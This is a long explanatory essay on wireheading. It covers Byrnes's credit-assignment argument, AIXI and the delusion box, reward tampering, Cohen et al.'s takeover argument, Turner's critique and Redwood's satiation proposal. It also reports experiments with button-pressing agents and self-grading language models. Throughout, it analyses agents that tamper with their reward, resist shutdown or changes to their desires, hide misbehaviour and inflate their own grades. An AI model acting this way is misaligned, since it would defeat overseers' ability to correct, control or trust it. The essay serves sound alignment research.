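| One candy after the lesson | candy and reward signal | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Seven stimulations | reward signal | 10 | 0.996 | 9.92 |
| One more candy | candy and reward signal | 1 | −3.96 | 4.96 |

After the stimulations, the child will choose the electrode over a candy every time. She has a dominant reward motive but is not a total hedonist, because she still values candy about as much as before. If the electrode broke, she would go to the shop for candy. So far the example supports Byrnes, since nothing has lowered the value she attaches to candy, however strong her desire for the electrode has become.

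### How another candy could do harm

The last row of the table is less favourable to him. The child eats one more candy with "reward signal" in mind. The summed prediction from the two concepts is a reward of about 10.92, but she gets 1. The error of about −9.92 is split equally between the concepts. The value of "candy" falls to about −3.96, so she would now avoid candy even though it tastes the same. This drop results from summing the predictions, which had protected "candy" from competition after the biology lesson.

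Animals show an effect of this kind, called overexpectation. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* describes the standard experiment. An animal first learns that each of two cues predicts a reward. The researcher then presents the cues together, followed by the same reward as before. After this second stage, rodents respond less to one of the cues alone than control animals do. In the Rescorla-Wagner explanation, which *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* also sets out, the animal adds the two predictions, receives less than the total, and lowers the value of both cues.

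In *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning in the amygdala*, for example, rats learned to expect two sucrose pellets after each of several sounds and after a light. The researchers then presented one of the sounds together with the light and still delivered two pellets. A rat that added its expectations would have predicted four. The researchers treat such overexpectation as a form of extinction, the loss of a learned response. Ordinary extinction happens when the reward stops, but these rats kept getting as many pellets as before.

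Overexpectation may therefore answer Byrnes's question of how everything else could lose its value. A person who had stimulated her reward circuit might think about that reward while eating with friends or listening to music. Each ordinary pleasure would be smaller than the combined prediction, so the friends, the music and "reward signal" would all lose value. More stimulation would restore the value of "reward signal" but not that of the friends or the music. In the example, another seven stimulations followed by another candy would lower the value of "candy" to about −6.46.

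The large negative values come from treating the concept of the reward signal as either on or off. A child who dislikes candy that much still has an attitude to something besides her reward, so she isn't a total hedonist either. Suppose instead that "reward signal" is active in proportion to the reward she anticipates, and so only a tenth as active for candy as for stimulation. The first candy after the stimulations would lower "candy" to about 0.50, and several more would bring it to about 0.02. "Candy" loses less value than in the on-or-off version, but the child ends up closer to total hedonism, because "candy" has almost no value, positive or negative, while "reward signal" keeps nearly all of its own.

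Both versions assume, often wrongly, that the child has nothing in mind but the reward signal while she stimulates herself. In practice she would see the button and feel herself press it. Those thoughts come just before the reward, so by Byrnes's own timing argument they should get much of the credit. Olds's rats, for example, ran to a particular place. If the value goes to the button, a candy that she eats somewhere else, without thinking about the button, keeps its value.

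For candy to lose its value, she must also be thinking about the reward signal when she eats it. If she eats one candy without that thought, the value of "candy" recovers from −3.96 to about −1.48, and after seven it is back to 0.96. She might never eat them, though, unless a friend pressed her to, because she now dislikes the idea of candy. For total hedonism, everything she values would have to lose its value in the same way, including people and projects that she mostly thinks about without reference to her own reward.

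The two predictions also might not add together. A light and a sound are separate events, so a rat may reasonably expect a reward from each. But someone who understands that candy causes the reward signal knows that the ideas of candy and the reward signal refer to the same reward, and might not expect it twice. The simple rule doesn't account for this knowledge. Whether a brain uses it probably depends on how its value function combines concepts, which experiments with lights and sounds can't settle.

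Finally, overexpectation may hide a value without removing it. Rescorla found that rats' responses to the cues later recovered spontaneously, and *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* extends the finding beyond mammals. It concludes that the original associations survive and that the Rescorla-Wagner model needs revising. If the same is true of human desires, a person whose interest in her friends had faded through overexpectation might regain it after some time away from the electrode. Overexpectation therefore looks more like a way to temporarily strengthen a dominant reward motive than a reliable way to produce total hedonists.

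### Is a strong drive trivial to avoid?

Byrnes claims that avoiding a strong wireheading drive is "trivial and automatic", which is nearly right if a strong drive means caring about nothing but reward. The child has valued something besides reward since her first candy, though she could later lose that value, for example through overexpectation. To become a total hedonist, she would have to lose all her other non-reward values too, so Byrnes can still reasonably expect total hedonism to be very rare among agents that learn this way.

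The claim is false under his 2022 definition, a willingness to do anything for more reward. The child had learned to value candy from eight candies, and seven stimulations were enough to make her choose reward every time. Under the credit-assignment rule, only the size of the reward limits how much value one concept can gain. The heaviest users of electrodes and drugs show that such a desire can dominate real brains for long periods, even if the person still values other things.

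A designer worried about what an AI system might do should therefore take little comfort from the word "trivial". Byrnes points out that a system that wants to wirehead would expect people to shut it down and repair it, so it might first try to take control of its surroundings. It would have reason to do this even if it also cared a little about other things.

Byrnes is much less confident that designers could avoid the weak drive. He thinks timing and built-in biases might reduce it, but removing it would probably require special techniques, such as finding the concept of reward inside the system and disconnecting it from the value function. One of his readers proposed leaving reward out of the world model's inputs so that the system would have no concept of reward. The reader admitted that this would fail if the system inspected its own running code.

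### How far neuroscience supports the model

The best-supported parts of Byrnes's model are those it shares with mainstream learning theory. Dopamine neurons pass the blocking test, and *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes another test they pass. Researchers present a new cue together with one that normally predicts reward, then withhold the reward, so the new cue comes to predict that no reward will follow. The neurons then show no dip in activity when no reward comes, and they respond strongly when one does. The new cue behaves as "candy" does once its value has turned negative, so the model's arithmetic is not the only reason to think that a cue can count against an expected reward.

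However, a single value for each concept is too simple. Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats wanted salt before they could learn that it was now good. Byrnes explains such cases by adding a second layer. The brain learns to predict that a plan involving the lever will lead to eating salt, and an inborn circuit then sets how attractive salt is based on the state of the body. This also explains why the thought of cake can become unpleasant to someone who feels sick. It means that a desire can rise or fall without any new credit assignment, so the value of candy in the worked example should vary with hunger.

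Byrnes also holds a more contentious view, that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function from which all human desires ultimately come, including the desire for justice. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter of learning from scratch, and most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, as opponents. His case against total hedonism doesn't depend on this view, because if people are born with some concepts and concerns, they would have to lose even more of them before they cared only about reward.

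The largest gap between these experiments and Byrnes's argument is that a tone that predicts a pellet is much simpler than friendship or a person's concept of her own reward signal. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* also found that how rats represent the stimulation depends on its frequency, so it may be a mistake to model an electrode as a very large candy. The evidence makes it plausible that learning from reward spreads value over many concepts, but it gives little indication of how much of that value the concept of reward itself would receive.

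### The 2026 revision

In January 2026, Byrnes revised the series that contains his 2022 argument. The new version still concludes that almost all people have a weak wireheading drive rather than a strong one, and his highlights in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* include no change to that argument. He did delete a passage claiming that the brain draws no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end, calling everything in it wrong, confused or redundant. The deletion removes a possible difficulty, because a total hedonist would be hard to define if brains did not distinguish ends from means. The argument about credit assignment did not rely on the deleted passage.

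Byrnes now advises designers to assume that an AI system's first learning environment will mostly stop mattering after the system has spent a long time in the real world, because it will keep learning and settle on whatever patterns of thought suit it there. This advice is in some tension with finders keepers, which relies on early desires lasting. The two are compatible as long as the early desires keep predicting reward well, but Byrnes accepts that a better predictor can displace the first one. Candy, for example, is an imperfect predictor, since recipes change and a tenth candy is less welcome than the first. A system that keeps learning has a long time to find a better predictor, and an accurate concept of its own reward signal would be an obvious candidate.

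## Ideal reward maximisers and whether training produces them

A system that keeps learning from reward may eventually want the reward signal itself. Designers could instead write the pursuit of reward directly into an agent's decision rule. Researchers have defined total hedonists of this kind in theory.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal reward maximiser is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1, and repeats. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12, AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 0.8.

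AIXI uses these probabilities to score each action it could take:

score of an action = expected reward at the next step + expected score of the best action after that.

AIXI runs the calculation a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action with the highest score. No real computer could do this, since there are infinitely many programs to consider. Theorists use AIXI to study what a reward maximiser would do if it were as good at learning and planning as possible.

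AIXI cares only about reward, as a total hedonist cares only about pleasure, whether or not it would feel anything. An agent whose reward motive was merely dominant would still save a sick friend whenever doing so didn't reduce its reward. The version of AIXI in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) chooses between actions with equal expected reward by alphabetical order.

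Byrnes's argument about credit assignment does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI has no learned desires for credit assignment to change. A child learns to want candy itself, whereas AIXI would seek candy only while its model predicted that candy would lead to reward. Total hedonism is therefore a coherent design, but it is an open question whether any agent people train would end up this way.

### The delusion box

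Ring and Orseau asked what AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The initial program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every reward into a 1.

Suppose a robot collects litter in a park and plans 100 steps ahead. It gets a reward of 1 for each piece it puts in a bin, and it manages this in six steps out of ten, so it can expect a total reward of 100 × 0.6 = 60 from collecting litter. If it sets up the box instead, it gets no reward during the 5 steps of setup and a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 95 steps, for a total of 95. A robot that chooses as AIXI does would therefore set up the box.

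A chance of about 8 per cent that the box will work is enough to make trying it worthwhile. If the attempt fails, the robot can go back to collecting litter and still earn 95 × 0.6 = 57, only 3 less than if it had never tried. If it succeeds, it earns 38 more than if it fails. Ring and Orseau derive a stricter condition, in which the agent uses the box if it thinks the probability that one exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is its average reward without the box. For this robot, that is about 71 per cent. Their figure is higher because they assume that a failed attempt earns nothing and that, if there is no box, the agent might earn the maximum reward without using one.

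How far ahead the robot plans also matters. Over 12 steps, collecting litter yields a reward of 7.2 and the box yields 7, so a robot that planned no further ahead would keep collecting litter, and an observer might think it cared about the park.

Ring and Orseau compare the agent's use of the box with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a drug user, changes only its reward. It can still reason and still receives all other input from its environment.

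### Judging the box by present values

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described another kind of agent, the observation-utility maximiser. It has a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way events might go, and it scores every plan with the utility function it has now. Suppose a second robot is of this kind and values each piece of litter in a bin at 1. It understands the delusion box as well as the first robot does and predicts the same stream of 1s. But a rigged sensor puts no litter in bins, so the robot scores the box at 0 and honest work at 60, and chooses the work.

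Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an advanced reward maximiser will keep working against each of its designers' attempts to stop it from wireheading, but that this problem disappears with Dewey's kind of agent.

Tomasik (2014) suggests that the difference depends on whether the agent judges an action by the standards it will have afterwards or by those it has now. An agent that uses its later standards can rewrite them so that whatever it has just done gets the top score. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses the same distinction to explain why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He cares about his health and his wife now, and he predicts that as an addict he would stop caring about them.

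An agent with a goal other than reward may still use the box. One of Ring and Orseau's agents judges whether it has met its goal by its observations alone, and it uses the box too. If its goal were to see a clean park, it could have the box show it one. Another, which tries to predict its inputs correctly, uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four kinds they studied, only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it cannot learn anything new about the outside world from it.

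The name "observation-utility" is a little misleading. The second robot declines because its utility function is about the litter and takes into account that the robot itself produced the stream of 1s.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of tampering that call for different protection. In its main example, an agent gains a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond. The agent could tamper with its reward function so that rocks earn points, then push in all three and collect 3. If it scores this plan with its present function, the plan is worth −3, so the agent has no incentive to follow it. The agent could also tamper with the function's inputs, for example by painting the rocks to look like diamonds. Its present function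 might then award 3 points for three painted rocks, unless the function scores what the agent believes about the rocks rather than how they look.

### Learning what to value

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program. If the program maximises its reward and is clever enough, it will make its sensors report a win, whereas a program with a utility function for winning positions will try to win. That utility function is easy to write down because winning at chess is easy to define, but it is hard to write one for making people happy. Everitt and Hutter add that the reward maximiser would enter Nozick's experience machine and the utility maximiser would not.

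They propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They prove that this alone does not help, because the agent would count high rewards from a rigged sensor as evidence of high utility, and so would give every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser does. They therefore add a constraint that the agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match what it believes about the utility of the resulting situation. For example, a chess program with no idea which positions win might think there is a one in three chance that a given position deserves a reward of 1. If it also predicts that a rigged sensor will certainly report 1, the two do not match, so it may not rig the sensor.

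Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Your belief about whether there is milk should change when you see it, not when you decide to look. Wireheading is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

The constraint works in their model, but designers would have to give the agent initial beliefs that fit together in the right way. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. An agent that learns its values from people can also go wrong by changing what those people want. *Embedded Agency* considers a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug. An agent trying to satisfy human desires would have a reason to hand it out, because those desires would then be easier to satisfy.

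### Can an agent observe what its goal is?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from reward faces an ambiguity it can never resolve. Suppose a supervisor sends the litter robot a 1 each time it fills a bin. The robot can hypothesise that its goal is to fill bins or that its goal is to make 1s arrive, and everything it observes during its ordinary work fits both hypotheses.

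The robot could test them by sending itself a 1 while the bins are empty. If the 1 registers as a reward, the second hypothesis's prediction was correct. The supervisor would call that 1 a false message, but the robot observes nothing that marks it as false. It only ever observes rewards that have arrived, so, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute" the second hypothesis. The robot then has a reason to take control of how its reward arrives.

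The full argument, which ends in catastrophe, depends on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
- It plans sensibly under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It does not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
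- If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption is open to doubt, since designers could try to build in such a bias, and Byrnes suspects that brains have one against abstract concepts. The argument also assumes that the agent uses its reward to work out what to pursue. One critic describes a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation he has known, but does not take them because he realises they would also change what he seeks. The monk has a good hypothesis about where reward comes from, but he isn't pursuing reward.

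A video game player that keeps revising its idea of success to match the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, will behave as a reward maximiser whatever its deeper motives. The monk does not revise his idea of success in this way. Cohen and colleagues' argument is strong for agents that do, but it gives little evidence about whether training produces them.

### Turner's case against reward as the target

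In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training usually doesn't produce ideal reward maximisers. He accepts that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, but thinks this doesn't matter in practice, because he knows of no real learning method whose agents become more like AIXI as they improve.

Turner uses "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That choice alone is hedonism-lite, and to be reward optimisers they would have to make the same choice about their friends and everything else. His definition therefore describes something close to a dominant reward motive.

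Turner's main argument resembles Byrnes's argument about credit assignment. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts trash in a can. The system is processing information about trash as it does this, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, grab it and put it away. Later the system learns that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button. Doing so would strengthen a habit of pressing it, but the system does not yet have that habit or any other reason to press it.

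A sceptic might ask why the system wouldn't think early on, "if I put this trash away, I'll get reward", and why training wouldn't strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the room is blue, one could equally ask why the system wouldn't learn to put trash away in order to see a blue wall. But a blue wall accompanies success only in blue rooms, whereas reward accompanies it in every room and every task, which weakens this reply. Turner allows that training on many tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would be useful in all of them.

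Theorems guarantee that certain learning methods will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If these theorems applied to people, Turner says, the existence of cocaine on the other side of the world would be enough to send you travelling there. They don't apply because they require the learner to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon die.

He also argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care about that as such. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, training favours agents that like red objects as much as agents that like reward.

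Turner expects reward to be a secondary motive for advanced systems, as it is for people. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns "model-free policy gradient" methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world to plan with. This is a large restriction, because Byrnes, Cohen and most others who worry about wireheading have in mind systems that plan.

### Replies to Turner

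The writer Gwern replied that some algorithms plainly do optimise reward. AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, searches for the moves most likely to win, and its reward function rewards winning. This shows that learning systems can pursue what the reward function scores, but AlphaZero is not a candidate for wireheading, because its model of Go includes the board and stones but not a computer on which it could change the score.

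Gwern's more interesting reply is that even the methods in Turner's note can produce an agent that pursues reward. If a left lever gives a reward of 1 and a right lever gives 0, a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left one. If someone then swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever until further training slowly changes it. Now suppose a network with a memory and a record of its past rewards is trained by the same method while the rewards swap from time to time. After training stops, it may pull the wrong lever perhaps five times following a swap and then switch. Its connections haven't changed, so it must have learned a procedure for finding whichever lever gives the reward.

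The second network pursues reward in a way that the first does not. This doesn't show whether it would wirehead, because it can only choose between two levers. To find out, an experimenter would have to let it tamper with its record of past rewards.

A commenter on Turner's essay thinks that training favours reward-seeking whenever the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from the intended task, as it sometimes will under any imperfect reward function. Suppose the supervisor in the park cannot see behind the benches. Training will favour a robot that picks up only what it expects to be rewarded for, because it will skip that area and score higher than a robot that wants the park clean and spends time there for no reward. The commenter also finds the example of evolution less convincing, because people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and further selection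 would presumably strengthen it.

This is the best reason to doubt Turner's conclusion, but it depends on how often the two robots score differently and on whether training ever produces the second one to compare with the first. If they score the same, training does not favour either.

The same commenter questions how much we can learn about AI from humans. Turner treats humans as reinforcement learners in the relevant respects, so he counts the fact that most of them do not wirehead as evidence about reinforcement learners in general. The commenter replies that a lot besides reinforcement learning seems to happen in human brains. If inborn machinery unconnected with reward helps keep people attached to their children and friends, an AI system without it might not form such attachments.

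In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes one way people may be special. He thinks compassion depends on a learned model of other people, which the brain updates only when someone is physically present. A man who benefits from cheating an absent friend therefore doesn't gradually learn to feel fine about the friend's suffering. An AI system that constantly updated all its desires would lack this protection. The surveys and addiction studies show that creatures that learn partly from reward can value many things, but they are much weaker evidence about systems that learn in other ways or from reward alone.

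### Where continued learning leads

Byrnes agrees with Turner that agents first come to want things in the world. But he expects prediction errors to keep bringing their desires closer to the reward function, even in ways that the designers would hate. For example, if people's approval counts towards the reward, a capable system could learn to get that approval by kidnapping their families. Byrnes compares the process to a river flowing to the sea, because designers can try to redirect it but the pressure is constant.

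*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* concludes that, in the extreme case, the agent maximises its reward function. Such an agent would make nearly the same choices as a total hedonist, although it might never think about reward. The two would act differently if they were told that candy no longer produced any reward. A total hedonist would stop buying candy at once, while an agent with a perfectly fitted desire for candy would buy some more, find it disappointing and only then lose interest, as Byrnes's depressed woman did with jazz.

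Total hedonism may be very rare as a motive among agents that learn from reward, but an agent with other motives could come to behave much as a total hedonist would.

Designers could switch off the learning of desires after a while, but Byrnes thinks this brings other dangers, and he offers no solution to them. The system's desires from then on would depend on accidents such as the order of its early experiences. If it wanted something vague like human flourishing, its idea of flourishing would also shift as it learned more about the world, perhaps in ways that people would find appalling.

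### Avoiding experiences that change desires

An agent may resist being trained into a reward maximiser. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". He also imagines a man leading a long disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. An AI system might resist more directly, for example by lowering its own learning rate.

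Turner uses the same idea to explain why most people do not wirehead. In one of his examples, an agent has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and then learns of a maze containing a blueberry that gives 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead, it will stay out of the maze, because it would otherwise end up with fewer raspberries. A critic objects that an agent that can predict this can also predict the reward of 100, and will seek it.

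Each of them is right about a different agent. An agent that chooses by predicted reward, like the first litter robot, enters the maze, while one that chooses by what it currently values, like the second, stays away. Turner's example shows that a reward-trained agent can protect its desires once it has them, provided it does not plan by adding up expected rewards.

Byrnes thinks most capable agents will want to prevent changes to their desires, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. People often welcome such changes and describe them as growing wiser. Some changes are also hard to avoid. An agent can refuse a cigarette or a maze because it sees a single decision with large consequences. But each unrewarded trip behind the benches would slightly reduce the litter robot's interest in the litter there, and the robot would find that much harder to refuse. It could prevent the change only by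 staying away from the benches or interfering with its own learning.

Designers also cannot count on this resistance to be helpful, because an agent will protect bad desires as readily as good ones. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, points out that an AI system might seize its reward button simply to stop people from using it to change its values. This would look like wireheading, even though the system might never press the button.

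### A recipe for a single-minded agent

Byrnes's reward button shows how designers could defeat these protections on purpose. After the system had learned about the world, for instance from videos, they would remove its other desires and then introduce the button. One reader of *Reward button alignment* doubts that the system would go on wanting presses, because human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug. Byrnes replies that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, so a system without other drives would have no desire that competed with wanting presses.

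The system would still want button presses rather than the reward signal. To make it want the signal, its designers would probably have to make sure it was thinking about the signal just before each reward arrived.

Such a system could be very useful for a time. Byrnes imagines giving it an account with $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from that account and a year's check finds no lawbreaking. This could work even if the system doesn't care about him or the law, as long as it believes he will keep his word and it has no easier way to get the button pressed. Once it is powerful enough to have an easier way, he finds its behaviour hard to predict. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, make many more buttons, or even breed people to press them enthusiastically.

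Nick Bostrom suggested a way to make such bargains safer in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Byrnes quotes. The system would value secret strings of numbers, which it could not produce by wireheading. The first string would give it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on. It would then have little reason to risk losing the next string in an attempt to get many. Byrnes thinks this would be only slightly better than a button on a wall. Nobody currently knows how to give an AI system such a precise goal, and the system might still doubt that people would hand over the strings.

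### Why a reward motive could be dangerous

An agent that wants only a stream of 1s could still have reason to interfere with people, because they might switch it off. The first litter robot gets its 95 points only if nobody does. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone notices the idle robot and switches it off, its expected total falls to about 61, barely more than it would get by doing its job. Spending another 30 steps removing the risk would be worthwhile, if the robot could do so safely, because it would still have 65 steps of guaranteed reward. If it planned a million steps ahead, removing even a tiny risk would be worth a great deal of effort.

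Ring and Orseau reach a similar result formally. When the environment can alter the agent's program, an ideal reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves, under certain conditions, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box supplies the reward, so the agent only has to protect the box and itself. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which summarises Cohen and colleagues' argument, warns that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

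An agent that wants its reward button pressed has the same reasons to protect its supply of reward. An agent with a dominant reward motive would spare people if doing so didn't reduce its reward, but leaving them able to switch it off would nearly always reduce it. With hedonism-lite, the outcome depends on how strongly the agent's other values weigh against harming people, and those values could also be bad.

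### Paying an AI system not to tamper

If an AI system wants reward, its developers could give it some. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy any unintended desire that takes few resources to satisfy, as long as they do not catch the system doing anything dangerous. The proposal is modelled on how a society can deal with hunger. Most people would steal if it were the only way to eat, so a sensible society makes sure that they can eat without stealing.

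The usual alternative is to punish misbehaviour whenever developers find it. Redwood Research fears that this teaches a reward-seeking system to hide its misbehaviour better, until the developers see none and the system is confident enough to take control.

In the park, the supervisor could reward the robot with 0.98 a step for leaving its sensor alone, and another 0.02 for each piece of litter so that it still has a reason to work. Over 100 steps, it would then get about 99 by working honestly and 95 from the box, so it would leave the box closed. If it planned 1,000 steps ahead, it would again get more from the box, 995 compared with 992. But a 1 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything would reduce the 995 to 985, and the robot would cooperate. If it also thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the supervisor would never give the reward, honest work would be worth only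 972, less than the box.

Redwood Research's proposal has the same weak points. A system that wants only rewards that are easy to provide should cooperate unless it is nearly certain it would succeed by not cooperating, or it does not trust its developers. Developers would therefore have to keep their promises, even during experiments. They would also have to find out what the system wants by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whichever easily provided outcome it likes best. The rewards need not be expensive. If a system wants training updates that reinforce its behaviour, developers could compute them without applying them to the version in use, provided the system doesn't mind.

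Systems given plenty of reward might make less effort. A hungry dog works hard while its trainer is holding the food, but it is less reliable when it is out of the trainer's sight and near a spilled bag of food. Redwood Research is thinking mainly of work that people cannot check, such as AI safety research, where a system eager for high scores might cut corners.

The proposal would not restrain a system far more powerful than humanity, because such a system could be almost certain of winning. Satisfying the desire for reward could even make a weaker system more dangerous. If nine-tenths of its unintended motivation were a desire for reward and one-tenth a desire for power, satisfying the desire for reward would leave the desire for power as the main influence on its behaviour, though the system would still be unusually careful not to get caught.

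## Experiments and observations on AI systems

The litter robot and its delusion box are hypothetical, but researchers have built small agents that face the same choice. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) put a simplified version of AIXI in a maze. One tile held a dispenser that gave rewards. A blue tile would alter the agent's sensors so that every reward registered as the largest number the program could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the blue tile was within six steps, then went straight to the blue tile. After that, it had no reason to prefer one action over another.

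Like AIXI itself, the agent was a total hedonist by construction, so the demonstration can't tell us whether training would produce one.

### A button that satisfies every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used learning agents in two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earns a reward of almost 1 for finishing quickly and less for finishing slowly.

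Beginners rarely finish by luck, so Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step, and falls when the agent does the matching thing. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and

reward for a step = D before the step − D after it.

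At the start, the drive D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key removes the need to grasp and gives a reward of about 0.25. If the need then grows back to 0.5, the agent loses the same amount. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they cannot exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents a button that resets all three needs to 0. One press at the start collects the full 0.75, and later presses only recover the reward lost as the needs grew, so an agent that only presses the button gets at most 0.75. In every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could get at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the task, so a total hedonist that understood the rules would do both.

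In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents trained without the button learned to solve the task reliably, compared with 2 of 80 trained with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents without the button succeeded, and none of the 20 with it did.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, unlike the lever-pressing of Olds's rats. An agent that picked among its seven actions at random would press the button on about 14 per cent of steps. In DoorKey, agents whose needs grew slowly pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, and agents whose needs grew faster on 19 to 27 per cent. These rates were enough to collect 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75. The agents usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one episode in six.

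Metoyer's untested explanation is that random pressing already earns nearly all the reward available from the needs. Training then mostly adjusts the timing of the presses, and the rare reward for reaching the goal has little effect among the many small ones. The training logs fit this account. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal by chance at some point. Of these, 77 later failed, and only 7 of those 77 had partly learned how to get there.

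Penalizing button presses solved the problem. In DoorKey with slow-growing needs, 1 of 20 agents solved the task when presses carried no penalty, 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01 per press, and all 20 when it was 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted only about 3 successes at a penalty of 0.1. When there was no button to reset the hunger-like reward, adding that reward raised the number of successes from 11 of 20 to 20 of 20.

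Metoyer calls the agents' behaviour wireheading, which is fair because the button changes an input to the reward function. But the behaviour is poor evidence that they wanted reward, since they collected less than half of what was available. PPO, the algorithm that trained them, does not plan. Some agents without a button did even worse. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, which satisfied one need while the other two grew. Each pick-up brought reward, but over an episode their needs subtracted between 1.27 and 1.54 from their reward.

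An experimenter could test for reward-seeking by moving the reset to a different action after training. A reward-seeking agent would look for the new button, whereas an agent acting from habit would keep pressing the old one. Metoyer's networks have no memory of earlier steps, so they probably could not pass this test.

The result also suggests a possible problem with Redwood Research's proposal to fulfil an AI system's easily satisfied desires, which relies on the system recognising that it benefits from cooperating. Metoyer's agents would have done better by solving the task, but they never learned to.

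### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own reward. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them under three conditions:

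- **Control:** The model answers, and its reward depends on an outside check of the answer.
- **Honest:** The model also gives itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward still depends only on the outside check.
- **Selfgrade:** The model's own grade is the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama soon graded its summaries at about 0.95. Their accuracy, which Africa and Ting measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The gap between average grade and average accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

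The models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although this did not increase their reward. On the other two tasks, their grades were accurate or slightly too low. Much of the inflation on summaries was therefore ordinary overconfidence, which the reward made worse.

None of this requires a model to seek reward. Suppose a model grades itself 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so its average reward is 0.8. The training algorithm strengthens whatever came with an above-average reward, so the model gives more 1s and fewer 0.6s, until it gives only 1s. The model does not need to know that the grade is its reward. Africa and Ting prove that giving the top grade every time is the best policy if honest work always earns less. Their proof identifies the behaviour that training will favour, but does not show whether the model seeks reward.

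The experiment shows wireheading in the sense that the models controlled the measurement of their own success. To find out whether they sought reward, one would have to convince a trained model that low grades now earned more reward. If it sought reward, it would start giving itself zeros instead of continuing to give itself 1s out of trained habit. Telling the model this in a prompt would not be enough, because it might give itself zeros only because it read the statement as an instruction.

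### Training that rewards cheating

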